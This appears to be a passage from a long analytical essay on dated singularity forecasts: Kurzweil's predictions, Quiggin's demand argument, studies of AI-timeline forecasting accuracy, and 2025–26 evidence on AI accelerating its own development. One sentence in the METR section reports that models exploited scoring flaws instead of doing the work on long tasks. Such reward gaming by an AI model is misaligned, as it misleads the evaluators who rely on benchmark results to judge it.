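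Kurzweil's answer on complexity is better. He argues that the brain's design is simpler than it looks because the genome that specifies it is fairly small and the brain repeats the same structures many times. The cerebellum, for instance, repeats one basic wiring pattern billions of times. But a short description can still be very hard to discover. As one reader noted in the discussion below *Review of Kurzweil, ‘The Singularity is Near’*, the size of the genome doesn't show how hard the program would be to write or how much computing power it would need.

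AI has since advanced mainly by another route. In 2024, Kurzweil credited its breakthroughs to new algorithms and large amounts of data, which is closest to Allen's option of building something from scratch. The complexity brake may well slow neuroscience, but AI could advance without first needing progress in neuroscience. This weakens both Allen's objection and Kurzweil's original reason for expecting the software on time, even if it does arrive on time.

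### Quiggin's knife-edge

In *Singularity draft review*, the economist John Quiggin (2005) accepted that computing would keep getting cheaper and asked what people would do with it. The answer depends on the elasticity of demand, which measures how strongly purchases respond to price. If the price halves and people buy twice as much, the elasticity is one and total spending stays the same.

If the price of computing halves ten times, computing becomes about a thousand times cheaper. Total spending on it then rises 32-fold if the elasticity is 1.5, but falls to a thirty-second if the elasticity is 0.5. In the first case, computing makes up a growing share of the economy, and growth speeds up towards the pace of the computer industry. In the second, computers do much the same things as before at almost no cost, and the rest of the economy carries on as usual. Quiggin calls this a "knife-edge"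 because growth continues at its familiar rate only if the elasticity stays very close to one.

He gave communications as an example of rapid takeover. Technical progress in that field had run at 4 or 5 per cent a year for decades, then jumped to about 70 per cent around 1990 for anything that could be digitized. Even so, he judged the elasticity for computing as a whole to be only a little above one, and he was not convinced the singularity was near. He did not rule out a very large acceleration, and thought even a small chance of one was worth planning for.

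Kurzweil assumes, without saying so, that demand for computing will keep up with its falling price. In his calculation, the price falls a billionfold between the early 2030s and the mid-2040s while yearly spending stays at a trillion dollars, so people must find uses for a billion times more computing. With a price elasticity of demand of 0.5, they would buy only about 32,000 times more.

Quiggin also suggested why the elasticity might stay near one. In weather forecasting, each equal step in quality multiplies the computing power required. If most valuable problems are like this, a billionfold increase in computing power would bring something like thirty steps of improvement, which is useful but much less dramatic than a billionfold increase in intelligence. This seems a stronger objection to 2045 than any doubt about chips, because it would apply even if Kurzweil's price forecast were right.

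Quiggin (2026), in *The Singularity has been postponed*, republished the review in October 2026 and commented that it had anticipated nearly all the current claims about AI and growth. He posted it again in late November, in *The singularity and the knife-edge* (Quiggin, 2026). In the introduction, he asks whether demand for AI will grow fast enough to pay for the data centres. He finds it slightly more plausible that AI will transform some fields, such as coding and mathematics, and leave others largely alone, but adds that no one can tell for sure.

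### The 2029 prediction and the bet

Kurzweil's other famous date is 2029. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), he predicted that by then a computer would pass the Turing test by conversing in text so well that people couldn't distinguish it from a human. In 2005 he expected the hardware to match one human brain to cost about $1,000 by around 2020, and the software to take about a decade longer.

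This forecast depends less on chip prices than the 2045 forecast does. A laboratory can spend far more than $1,000 on a machine, so slower progress in hardware would not necessarily delay the first success by much.

Alan Turing did not specify how to run the test. Kurzweil has a bet on the result with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor, and Kurzweil says they wrote rules that make the test much harder than other interpretations do. So a chatbot that fools people in a short, casual conversation would not settle the bet.

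Kurzweil has also stated the prediction in a stronger form. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes him as saying that by 2029 an AI will "do everything that any human being can do". A machine could pass a text test and still be unable to repair a roof. It could also be better than people at most intellectual work and fail the test, because, as Kurzweil points out, solving any mathematics problem instantly would reveal that it was a machine. Anyone judging the prediction in 2029 will therefore need to specify which version they mean.

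### What changed in 2024

*The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024) keeps both dates and the law of accelerating returns. Kurzweil stresses that he uses "singularity" as a metaphor and does not expect anything to become infinite. He had earlier claimed, in a line quoted in *Machines of Loving Grace*, that by 2045 people would multiply their effective intelligence "a billion fold" by merging with machines. In the 2024 book, they instead extend their minds "many millions-fold".

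If "many millions" means ten million, the new target is a hundred times smaller than the old one. With a doubling every sixteen months, it would be reached about nine years sooner. Lowering the target without moving the date is a reasonable response to slower progress, but it isn't consistent with having been on schedule all along.

Kurzweil's 2005 calculation counted computers wherever they were, but his 2024 version treats the singularity as the expansion of people's own minds, so it also requires connecting brains to computers. He expects that in the 2030s people will link the upper layers of the neocortex, the brain's outer layer, to simulated neurons in the cloud. The machine part of a person's mind would then have thousands of times the capacity of the biological part, and many millions of times its capacity by 2045.

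At a doubling every sixteen months, going from a thousandfold to ten millionfold takes almost eighteen years, so the link would have to exist by 2027. On a more generous reading, the increase is from five thousandfold to two millionfold, which takes between eleven and twelve years, so the link could arrive as late as 2033. Spending more on computing each year could shorten either period.

Kurzweil relies on nanotechnology to make the connection. In *Robots in your veins*, a New York Times review of the book, Rich points out how much of the vision depends on putting microscopic robots into people's blood vessels. The 2005 book already had these robots in the bloodstream to extend life, but the date now depends on them in a way that the original calculation did not.

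We can't predict from the price of computing when such robots will work. In 2005, Quiggin remarked that nanotechnology had produced much hype and little progress, and that people often used the word for ordinary electronics with very small parts. *Review of Kurzweil, ‘The Singularity is Near’* objects more generally that Kurzweil chose technologies that fit his law and left out those that don't. One reader gave the example of the speed record for crewed aircraft, which dated from 1976. Kurzweil could reply that aircraft are not an information technology, but a robot that has to travel safely through blood vessels isn't purely one either.

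### What would count as on schedule in 2026?

Under the appendix formula in Kurzweil's original calculation, $1,000 should buy the equivalent of one human brain in 2023 and ten brains, or 10¹⁷ calculations per second, in 2026, with the amount doubling every ten or eleven months. Extending Kurzweil's own later figures to 2026 gives about 2.6 × 10¹⁵ calculations per second for $1,000, roughly a quarter of a brain and a fortieth of the predicted amount. On this measure, progress is behind the forecast, and it will fall further behind every year if the doubling time stays at sixteen months.

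The 2024 version has no such formula, and Kurzweil expects only simple brain–computer interfaces to become part of daily life over the coming decade. But a high-capacity link that many people can use in the 2030s would first need years of animal and human trials. To be on schedule, researchers in 2026 should at least be able to show microscopic devices that reach the neocortex of a living animal through its blood vessels, exchange signals with large numbers of neurons there, and do no serious harm.

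## How have dated predictions of this kind turned out?

Kurzweil's two main dates are still in the future, so the best way to judge them is by how earlier predictions turned out. The predictions that the world would end in 2012 and that its population would become infinite in 2026 both failed, but they were based on an ancient calendar and a fitted curve. Forecasts of human-level AI, which people have been making since 1950, are more like Kurzweil's.

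### The first dates to come due

Four early predictions of machine intelligence did not come true by their dates. In 1950 Alan Turing estimated that by 2000 a computer would pass his conversation test about 30 per cent of the time. Herbert Simon, an economist who helped found AI research, wrote in 1965 that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years. Good expected his ultraintelligent machine by the end of the twentieth century. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky of MIT as saying that a machine with the general intelligence of an average person was three to eight years away, though Minsky said the reporter had misquoted him.

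The roboticist Hans Moravec predicted hardware more accurately. In *Mind Children* (1988), he estimated that ten trillion calculations per second would match a human brain and that a supercomputer would reach this speed by 2010. Supercomputers reached it in the early 2000s, but nobody knew how to make them think like a person. Yudkowsky's 2021 date, which he also took from hardware trends, passed without a singularity. Both predictions relied on a doubtful inference from computing speed to intelligence, and Kurzweil's 2045 date depends on the same inference.

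A list like this proves little, however, because we remember forecasts such as Simon's partly for how badly they failed. A fair test needs a set of forecasts that nobody selected for having failed.

### Ninety-five predictions

*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) used the largest collection of AI predictions then available. Two researchers had compiled it for the Singularity Institute, later renamed MIRI, by searching the literature. It contained 257 predictions made since 1950, of which 95 gave some kind of date for human-level AI.

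Few of the 95 predictions gave a simple year, so Armstrong converted each to a single date. He used the midpoint of a range, the year a forecaster gave a 50 per cent chance, or the median answer from a group of experts. If someone predicted only superintelligence or some partial form of AI, he used that date unchanged. Some cases required judgement, such as a 1993 prediction of "within thirty years", which could mean a range with a midpoint of 2008 or an end date of 2023.

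Forecasters most often predicted that AI would arrive 15 to 25 years later. Of the 62 predictions that Armstrong and Sotala classed as expert, 21 (34 per cent) gave a date 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the other 33 (39 per cent). The dates also varied widely, and two experts' predictions were often fifty years apart.

Forecasts may cluster around twenty years because that is near enough to make the forecaster's work seem important, but too far away for anyone to check the forecast during the forecaster's career. Armstrong and Sotala considered the cluster only weak evidence that experts prefer such dates. It could also arise because people who expect AI in two centuries have little reason to write articles about it. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* supports this second explanation, finding that surveys of similar people gave median dates roughly a decade later than the public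 statements did.

Fifteen of the predictions had already failed by 2012, and most of them dated from before the "AI winter", a slump in the field in the 1980s and 1990s. The people who made them had expected to wait about as long for AI as later forecasters did. Armstrong and Sotala took this as a sign that newer predictions might suffer from the same biases. But fifteen is a small sample, and predictions with short waits are overrepresented in it, because a longer-range one, such as a 1995 prediction of AI in 2045, could not have failed by 2012.

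Psychologists have found that experts do well at repeated tasks with quick feedback and badly at unique tasks without it, which is a more general reason to expect poor forecasts of human-level AI. A weather forecaster finds out the next day whether it rained. Most people who forecast human-level AI never get any feedback, and many of those in the database gave no model or intermediate prediction that anyone could check sooner.

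Armstrong and Sotala also tested the "Maes-Garreau law", named after the MIT researcher Pattie Maes and the writer Joel Garreau. According to this law, people predict that AI will arrive near the end of their own lives, just in time to save them from death. They could estimate the forecaster's lifespan for 55 predictions, and only 12 of the predicted dates (22 per cent) fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

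If the law were true, older forecasters would predict much shorter waits than younger ones. AI Impacts found almost no correlation (−0.017) between age and predicted wait in its edited version of the data, which counts against the strict form of the law. A looser form, that people prefer dates they can expect to live to see, is harder to test, because a forty-year-old who says "twenty years" fits it whatever the reason for the forecast.

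### The misread column

The best-known finding of the 2012 study, that experts and non-experts made indistinguishable predictions, resulted from a spreadsheet mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published data had no column showing who was an expert.

One column recorded how each prediction had been reached, with eight possible entries, such as "causal model", "outside view" and "expert authority". "Expert authority" seems to have meant that an expert gave an opinion without further reasons, or that a non-expert relied on experts. This label was applied to 62 predictions, the same number as the supposed experts. Kurzweil, Good, Moravec, Schmidhuber and the roboticist Rodney Brooks each appeared on both sides of the comparison, because they had given reasons on some occasions but not others. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had made the error.

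Armstrong then recounted the data using groups based on what the forecasters worked on.

| Group | Predicted AI in 10 to 25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

AGI researchers have tended to predict earlier dates than other AI researchers, although Armstrong called the data "incredibly sparse". For the period since 2000, AI Impacts counted only 13 predictions from AGI researchers, with a median date of 2033, and 16 from other AI researchers, with a median of 2051. The AGI researchers may have known more about the problem, or they may have entered the field because they already thought AGI was near. The data don't show which explanation is right.

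So the study does not show whether expertise helps in predicting when AI will arrive, because the corrected figures compare the groups with one another and not with what happened. The correction weakens the cluster but does not remove it, since predictions of 10 to 25 years ahead are still popular in every group except the last.

AI Impacts also removed duplicates, survey summaries and other doubtful entries, which left 65 predictions. All six predictions made before 1980 gave a wait shorter than the median of 30 years. If early and late forecasters had been equally optimistic, the probability of this would be 1.6 per cent. The early forecasters were therefore probably more optimistic than later ones, whose predicted waits stayed much the same for decades.

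### Kurzweil's marks

Another way to judge a forecaster is to check smaller predictions with earlier dates. Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) makes this possible by describing the years 2009 and 2019 in detail. Armstrong's *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013) split the 2009 chapter into 172 statements. Nine volunteers rated them on a five-point scale from true to false, with "cannot decide" in the middle. A second group, from a website for volunteer work, rated them separately. In 2020, 34 volunteers rated 105 statements about 2019 in the same way.

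| Judgement | 2009, first group | 2009, second group | 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True or weakly true | 42% | 30% | 24% |
| Cannot decide | 12% | 13% | 10% |
| False or weakly false | 46% | 57% | About 65% |

Of the predictions for 2019, 12 per cent were judged true, 12 per cent weakly true, 10 per cent undecidable, 15 per cent weakly false and about 50 per cent false. Kurzweil gave his own predictions for 2009 far higher marks. He counted 102 of 108 correct (94 per cent) on one occasion and 127 of 147 (86 per cent) on another.

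Some of this difference comes from how people count. Suppose the last three of four statements depend on the first. If the first is false, a volunteer who marks them separately records four failures, while Kurzweil might record one. Many statements were also vague, and Kurzweil read them more generously than strangers did. One reader noticed that he seemed to call things "common" when they were only available to buy. The 2009 volunteers may also have missed some little-known technologies that already existed.

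The volunteers often disagreed with one another. For the 2019 predictions, the typical spread of marks on a statement was about one point on the five-point scale. They were unanimous on only five statements, such as the one that phone calls would routinely include three-dimensional images projected into the eye. They judged all five false, and most concerned virtual reality. They gave their best marks to the prediction that a human underclass would still be an issue, followed by one about strong encryption and the continuing loss of privacy.

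Some of these statements were easier to get right than others. Kurzweil predicted that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, and also that local roads would still be mostly conventional. The prediction about local roads was true and earned a full mark, but almost anyone would have made it. Nobody asked other people in 1999 to make a comparable list, so we can't tell whether 42 per cent is a good score or a poor one. Armstrong thought it was much better than chance for such specific claims, and concluded that Kurzweil was an acceptable forecaster who was very bad at assessing himself. The conclusion about Kurzweil's self-assessment has better support, because it needs no comparison with other forecasters.

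Kurzweil's defenders object that many of his predictions came true a few years late. He expected the tipping point for solar power in about 2010, and one reader thought it unfair to call this wrong when solar power in Spain reached cost parity with the grid in 2012. Another reader pointed out in 2020 that speech recognition, glasses with live captions and translation during ordinary conversation had become practical only in the previous few years. Few people in 1999 would have expected these from the methods of the time. The same reader thought Kurzweil was generally better at predicting software than hardware and biology. For example, Kurzweil had expected chips made of carbon nanotubes, but chips were still made of silicon in 2020.

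The objection supports Kurzweil's sense of direction but not his dates. If his predictions are always ten years early, 2029 becomes 2039 and 2045 becomes 2055. If things take twice as long as he expects, the 2029 prediction from 1999 moves to 2059, and the 2045 prediction from 2005 moves to 2085. Nobody has established that his errors follow either pattern. Allowing for lateness would also excuse almost any forecaster who lists inventions, since most inventions that people can describe in detail and want to buy will eventually exist.

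A prediction can also come true for the wrong reason. Kurzweil wrote that by 2019 most meetings and most teaching would take place at a distance. This became true only in 2020, because of the COVID-19 pandemic.

### Forecasts that were too slow

In surveys of AI researchers, the expected date for AI has moved earlier. If AI were always twenty years away, that date would move back by one year every year. AI Impacts has repeatedly asked researchers who publish at leading venues when there will be a 50 per cent chance of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the latest results, gives the median answers.

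| Year of survey | Median date | Years away |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 2059 | 37 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 18 |

The median date moved 19 years closer over eight years, including a 12-year shift between 2022 and 2023. The 2023 survey had 2,778 respondents, according to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). The respondents also gave at least a 50 per cent chance that by 2028 an AI system would be able to build a payment-processing website from scratch, or write a song that listeners could not tell from a new one by a popular musician.

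These surveys have serious limits. About 10 per cent of the people invited in December 2024 replied, and 1,580 answers remained after AI Impacts removed people it had invited by mistake. Researchers at the leading AI companies were probably under-represented because those companies publish less than they used to. The wording of the questions also matters a great deal. In the 2024 survey, the median date for the automation of every occupation was 2098, 56 years later than the median for every task. Portfolio reports that the researchers who ran the survey could not fully explain the gap. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, adds that the people who answer may be unusually optimistic about their field.

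The shift also does not yet show that the median of 2061 was too late, because nobody knows whether high-level machine intelligence will arrive well before then. Shorter-term forecasts whose dates have already passed provide better evidence.

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with 169 participants, including experts on the risks it covered and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record on short-term questions. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of 172 questions that had a known answer by 2025. Both groups underestimated the pace of AI progress. An AI system reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The experts had put the probability of this at 8.6 per cent, and the superforecasters at 2.3 per cent. Across four AI benchmarks, including the Olympiad, the experts gave an average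 probability of 24.6 per cent to what happened, and the superforecasters 9.7 per cent.

The same people were too optimistic about climate technology. For example, they expected hydrogen from renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. So they did not underestimate technology in general. Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, which were to assume no change and to assume that the current trend would continue.

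Experts have kept underestimating AI progress. In a later panel, the median expert expected the best system to solve 14 per cent of the problems in a hard programming benchmark in 2026, and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concluded from results soon afterwards that this forecast was a substantial underestimate.

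A group that expected faster progress did better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers 421 people who answered a survey about 2025. Half of them expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030.

| Question for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Very hard mathematics problems (FrontierMath) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Open-ended machine learning problems (RE-Bench) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
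| Simple computer tasks (OSWorld) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Software repairs (SWE-Bench Verified) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybersecurity competitions (Cybench) | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the top national problem | 2% | About 0.6% |

The forecasts were good on mathematics and machine learning, too high on software repairs and public concern, and far too low on revenue and cybersecurity. This record is much better than the 2022 tournament's, but these forecasters were predicting only one year ahead, and many of them followed the field closely.

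Even accurate forecasts on such questions are little help in judging whose date for human-level AI is right. In Epoch AI's data, people who expected it by 2030 and people who expected it later were about equally accurate for 2025. Epoch AI suggests that one reason is that a person can expect benchmark scores to rise quickly and still doubt that the benchmarks measure much of what human-level AI would need. In the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament, accuracy on short-term questions similarly had almost no correlation with views on long-term risks.

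Forecasters have often set dates that were too early for general intelligence and too late for particular tests. Both errors can occur together because a program can pass a test without being generally intelligent. Kurzweil predicted in the 1980s that a computer would beat the human chess champion by 1998. One did in 1997, but it could only play chess. Newer systems are far more general, so success on a test today may mean more than it did then.

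### What believers do when the day passes

A failed date matters less if its supporters carry on as though it had succeeded. The most famous study of whether supporters do this is *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter. Dorothy Martin, who lived near Chicago, believed that aliens sent her messages. She expected a great flood on 21 December 1954 and told her followers that flying saucers would rescue them first. The psychologists and several paid observers joined the group under false pretences to watch what would happen.

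No saucers came. Early that morning Martin received a new message that the group had spread so much light that God had called off the flood. According to the book, members who had avoided publicity now rushed to tell the newspapers and became more eager to win converts. Festinger and his colleagues explained this as a way to reduce the discomfort of holding a belief that events had contradicted. Festinger called this discomfort "cognitive dissonance", and it became one of the best-known ideas in psychology.

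Kelly (2025), in *Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”*, challenges this account using Festinger's papers, including a box the archive recently unsealed. The researchers' notes show that the group was recruiting before the predicted date. In the autumn of 1954 a magazine published two letters about the prophecy from Charles Laughead, a physician in the group. On 18 December Riecken wrote that newspaper publicity had led to "a great deal of proselytizing". *When Prophecy Fails* describes two similar visits by strangers differently. It treats a long talk with a salesman in early December as a sign of how little the group recruited, but a talk with an air force sergeant two weeks later as energetic recruiting.

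The researchers also influenced what they were supposed to observe. Martin regarded Riecken as a spiritual figure and called him "Brother Henry". After the saucers failed to appear, Riecken mocked her first attempt at an explanation and walked out. Laughead followed him and, at his request, gave a passionate speech about keeping faith. Martin wrote the message that saved the prophecy only after Riecken had returned and announced that his doubts were gone.

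Kelly also argues that the belief did not last. The group soon broke up, and in 1955 Martin told the editor of a UFO magazine that she had not really expected a saucer to pick her up physically. She later taught under another name for decades. Her followers compiled her teachings in 24 volumes, which contain no defense of the prophecy or the message that replaced it.

Kelly's evidence about recruitment is strong, because it comes from the notes of the people he is criticising. His evidence about belief is weaker, because it relies partly on silence and he found no record that Laughead or his wife formally recanted. The book reports that the couple waited for another saucer in May 1955. Martin and the Laugheads certainly went on believing in messages from aliens.

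Other cases give little support to the idea that believers recruit harder after a prediction fails. Kelly cites studies of a Pentecostal group, a Baha'i group and the Jehovah's Witnesses, in which recruiting either did not increase or fell after a failed date. Melton's *Spiritualization and Reaffirmation* (1985) makes the more modest claim that groups usually survive a failed date by giving it a spiritual meaning and reaffirming their beliefs. Kelly replies that two of Melton's five examples of survival collapsed at once and a third lost many members. He adds that groups that collapse leave fewer traces, so scholars are more likely to study the survivors. The Jehovah's Witnesses have outlasted several failed dates, but they may be unusual.

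Martin gave up the date but went on believing in the aliens, and people who have dated the singularity have often done something similar. Meyer held on to the timewave for some years after 2012, Yudkowsky disowned his article about 2021 but still expected superhuman AI, and Kurzweil has kept his date but changed what he predicts for it. None of them needed to win more converts to keep believing the underlying idea.

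### What can a failed date show?

If human-level AI arrives in 2060, every earlier date predicted for it will have been wrong, and a sceptic in 2059 could point to more than a century of mistakes. If it never arrives, all the same dates will have been wrong as well. We would see the same failures so far in either case, so they don't show which is true.

The fact that human-level AI has not yet arrived is some evidence that it never will, but weaker evidence than people tend to think. Suppose that in 1965 someone gave a 50 per cent chance that it would never come, and spread the other 50 per cent evenly over the next 200 years. If it had not come by 2026, their chance of "never" should rise only to 59 per cent. Their chance that it would come within the next twenty years should also rise, from 5 per cent to 5.9 per cent, because the remaining probability is spread over fewer years. Someone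 who had put most of the probability on the first few decades would have to change their mind much more. The number of people who had published a date doesn't matter in either case.

Published dates help us judge the method that produced them. Suppose a method is equally likely to be good, with half of its dates right, or poor, with one in twenty right. After five independent misses, the chance that it is good falls from 50 per cent to about 4 per cent. A second or third date from the same author therefore deserves less trust than the first, unless the author has found and fixed what went wrong.

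Armstrong made a similar argument in *AI timeline predictions*, his first article on the database. He accepted that past failures do not prove modern experts wrong, since AI might be close this time. But he thought it very unlikely that experts with good information and no biases would expect the same waits as their mistaken predecessors. This is a reasonable suspicion about people who rely on intuition, though it is based on only fifteen failures. It is weaker against a forecast based on a measured trend, because we can check the trend directly.

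A failed prediction should not count against forecasts made by unrelated methods. The timewave's failure is no reason to doubt a forecast based on chip prices. But the accuracy of Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 and 2019 does bear on his prediction for 2045, because he used the same theory of accelerating technology for all three.

It is harder to say which other predictions belong in the comparison, and readers of Armstrong's article argued about this at length. One reader could think of few long-standing predictions like human-level AI except the Second Coming and flying cars. Others suggested nuclear fusion, which always seems to be 30 to 50 years away, and video calls, which people expected for decades before they became ordinary. Choosing different examples from this list can make AI look hopeless or inevitable. One reader thought such choices usually reflect what a person already believes,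 and recommended a wider range of dates in both directions. Another expected computers to master the board game Go by about 2030, apparently a cautious estimate for a much narrower problem, but a computer beat one of the world's best players in 2016.

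## Does the progress of AI in 2025 and 2026 support a near date?

Past failures don't show whether human-level AI is close now, but we can look at how fast current systems are improving. By November 2026 there was strong evidence that AI was getting better quickly, and fairly good evidence that it had begun to speed up its own development. An intelligence explosion of the kind Good described also requires each improvement to bring the next one sooner, and the evidence for that is much weaker.

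### How long a task can AI finish?

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, rates AI models by the length of the tasks they can complete. It has skilled professionals do most of its hundred or more software tasks and records how long they take. AI models then attempt the same tasks, and METR fits a curve relating each model's chance of success to the time people needed. The task length at which the curve predicts success half the time is the model's 50 per cent time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* stresses that the horizon measures task difficulty, and that the models usually finish several times faster than people.

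Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, listed the results by year in his newsletter, *Import AI 455* (2026).

| Year | Model | Approximate time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | GPT-3.5 | 30 seconds |
| 2023 | GPT-4 | 4 minutes |
| 2024 | o1 | 40 minutes |
| 2025 | GPT-5.2 | 6 hours |
| 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours |

The horizon grew 1,440-fold in about four years, or ten and a half doublings. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* puts the recent doubling time at roughly four months, down from seven. If it stays at four months, AI will be able to do tasks that take a person 2,000 hours, about a year's work, in the summer of 2028. At seven months, it would take until 2030.

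These dates, like Kurzweil's, depend on a threshold that someone has to choose. METR compared several curves for models released between 2019 and March 2025 and found that an exponential fitted much better than a hyperbola, so the trend up to then was not heading for infinity on any particular date. The doubling time has since shortened, as it would on a hyperbola, but a single change of pace could also be a switch to a steeper exponential.

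The measure has also reached the limit of its reliable range. METR considers values above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and Claude Mythos Preview, which it added in May 2026, scored at least 16 hours. Results on the longest tasks are the least certain. When METR (2026) enlarged its collection in January, it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, reviewers later found that in at least 16 per cent of the apparent successes on these long tasks, the model had exploited a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the work.

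METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs. They come with full instructions and a computer can mark the answers, so METR compares a model's performance with that of a new hire who knows nothing about the project. The technology writer Ramez Naam thinks this makes METR's chart badly misleading. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he uses figures from OpenAI and Google on how AI performs in the companies' own work. He reports that the length of the real tasks OpenAI's systems could complete with 80 per cent reliability grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted.

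This is a good reason not to read "12 hours" as a day and a half of a researcher's job. It is weaker evidence about the trend, because it covers only four months and comes mostly from OpenAI, since Anthropic has not published comparable data.

### What the companies report about themselves

Anthropic also reports that by May 2026, Claude had written more than 80 per cent of the code added to the company's products and systems, up from a few per cent before February 2025. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it counts lines of code and ignores their quality. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much as they would have without AI, and Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

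Anthropic repeats a more informative test with each new model. The model receives code that trains a small AI system and has to make the code run faster without breaking it. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast, and in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. The test measures running time, which leaves little room for flattering judgements, but the size of the gain depends on how inefficient the original code was.

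The evidence that AI can decide what to research is weaker. Anthropic found 129 moments when a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction, and had Claude models suggest a next step. Another copy of Claude, acting as judge and able to see how the work turned out, rated the best model's suggestion above the researcher's choice 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent in April 2026. But Anthropic had picked these moments because the researcher went wrong. In a separate set of 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 per cent of the time.

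According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI has disclosed that the share of its research computing power used to run AI coding tools grew a hundredfold in six months. That shows how heavily its researchers use AI, but not how much faster they make discoveries.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

The best evidence on this question comes from outsiders. METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and held about fifteen interviews. Anthropic gave METR free use of its models but no payment.

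METR concluded that, at least on well-specified tasks, Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR relied mainly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score and so can keep rising after models master any one test. Since October 2025 this score had grown at 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

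METR was confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models, did not cause the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of it. If so, AI contributed about 0.7 of the extra 0.9 and would by itself have raised the rate to about 1.7 times its earlier level, a large effect but less than a doubling. Both numbers are uncertain. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR would not have been surprised by an overall figure as low as 1.3 or as high as 3.

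Anthropic's own estimates had been rising. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes that the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, a technical document that Anthropic released with the model in September, gave a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. The card for a later model, Haiku 5.5, gave 1.7. METR's figure was higher because it included models that Anthropic had not released. Mowshowitz also quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold its safety policy calls "dramatic acceleration".

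The evidence for acceleration is much weaker without the unreleased models. Mowshowitz grants that someone looking only at public models could argue that progress jumped once, at Mythos, and otherwise kept the same pace. METR found a speed-up of only 1.4 times when it included models from all developers. It also warned that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent rate look more impressive than it is.

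Anthropic employees believed AI helped them far more than this. In informal polls, users of the most capable internal model said on average that it made them about twelve times as productive. METR treated the answers as very weak evidence. Even if they were accurate, the company would not have moved twelve times as fast. If AI made half of the research process twelve times as fast and left the other half unchanged, the whole process would be only about 1.85 times as fast. Anthropic already has this problem, because its engineers can't review code as quickly as Claude writes it.

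Outsiders cannot check much of METR's reasoning. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and METR says that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended this in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that the details were commercially sensitive and might help other developers go faster. That is a reasonable motive, but the public has to trust METR's judgement about what might stop the acceleration, which is the most important question for the future. METR saw no sign of a major obstacle in the next twelve months, but it changed its mind about possible obstacles several times during the visit and has little confidence in this conclusion.

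### A loop that fades and a loop that grows

A company can make rapid progress by hiring more people and buying more chips, but that progress will slow when it stops adding them. Cunningham and his co-authors, a group of economists, therefore ask what would happen if all such outside inputs were fixed. They call it a "self-sustaining acceleration" if AI would still improve at an ever higher rate. They reserve "intelligence explosion" for the extreme case in which capabilities reach infinity in finite time.

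Two imaginary laboratories have a fixed number of staff and chips, and each takes 12 months to double the efficiency of its AI algorithms for the first time. In the first laboratory, each doubling makes the AI more useful for research, so research goes 1.3 times as fast. But the easy ideas have been used up, so the next doubling requires 1.6 times as much work and takes 1.6/1.3, or about 1.23, times as long. In the second laboratory, each doubling makes research 1.6 times as fast and the next one requires only 1.3 times as much work, so it takes about 0.81 times as long.

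| Doubling | Loop that fades | Loop that grows |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 12 months | 12 months |
| 2nd | 14.8 months | 9.8 months |
| 3rd | 18.2 months | 7.9 months |
| 4th | 22.4 months | 6.4 months |
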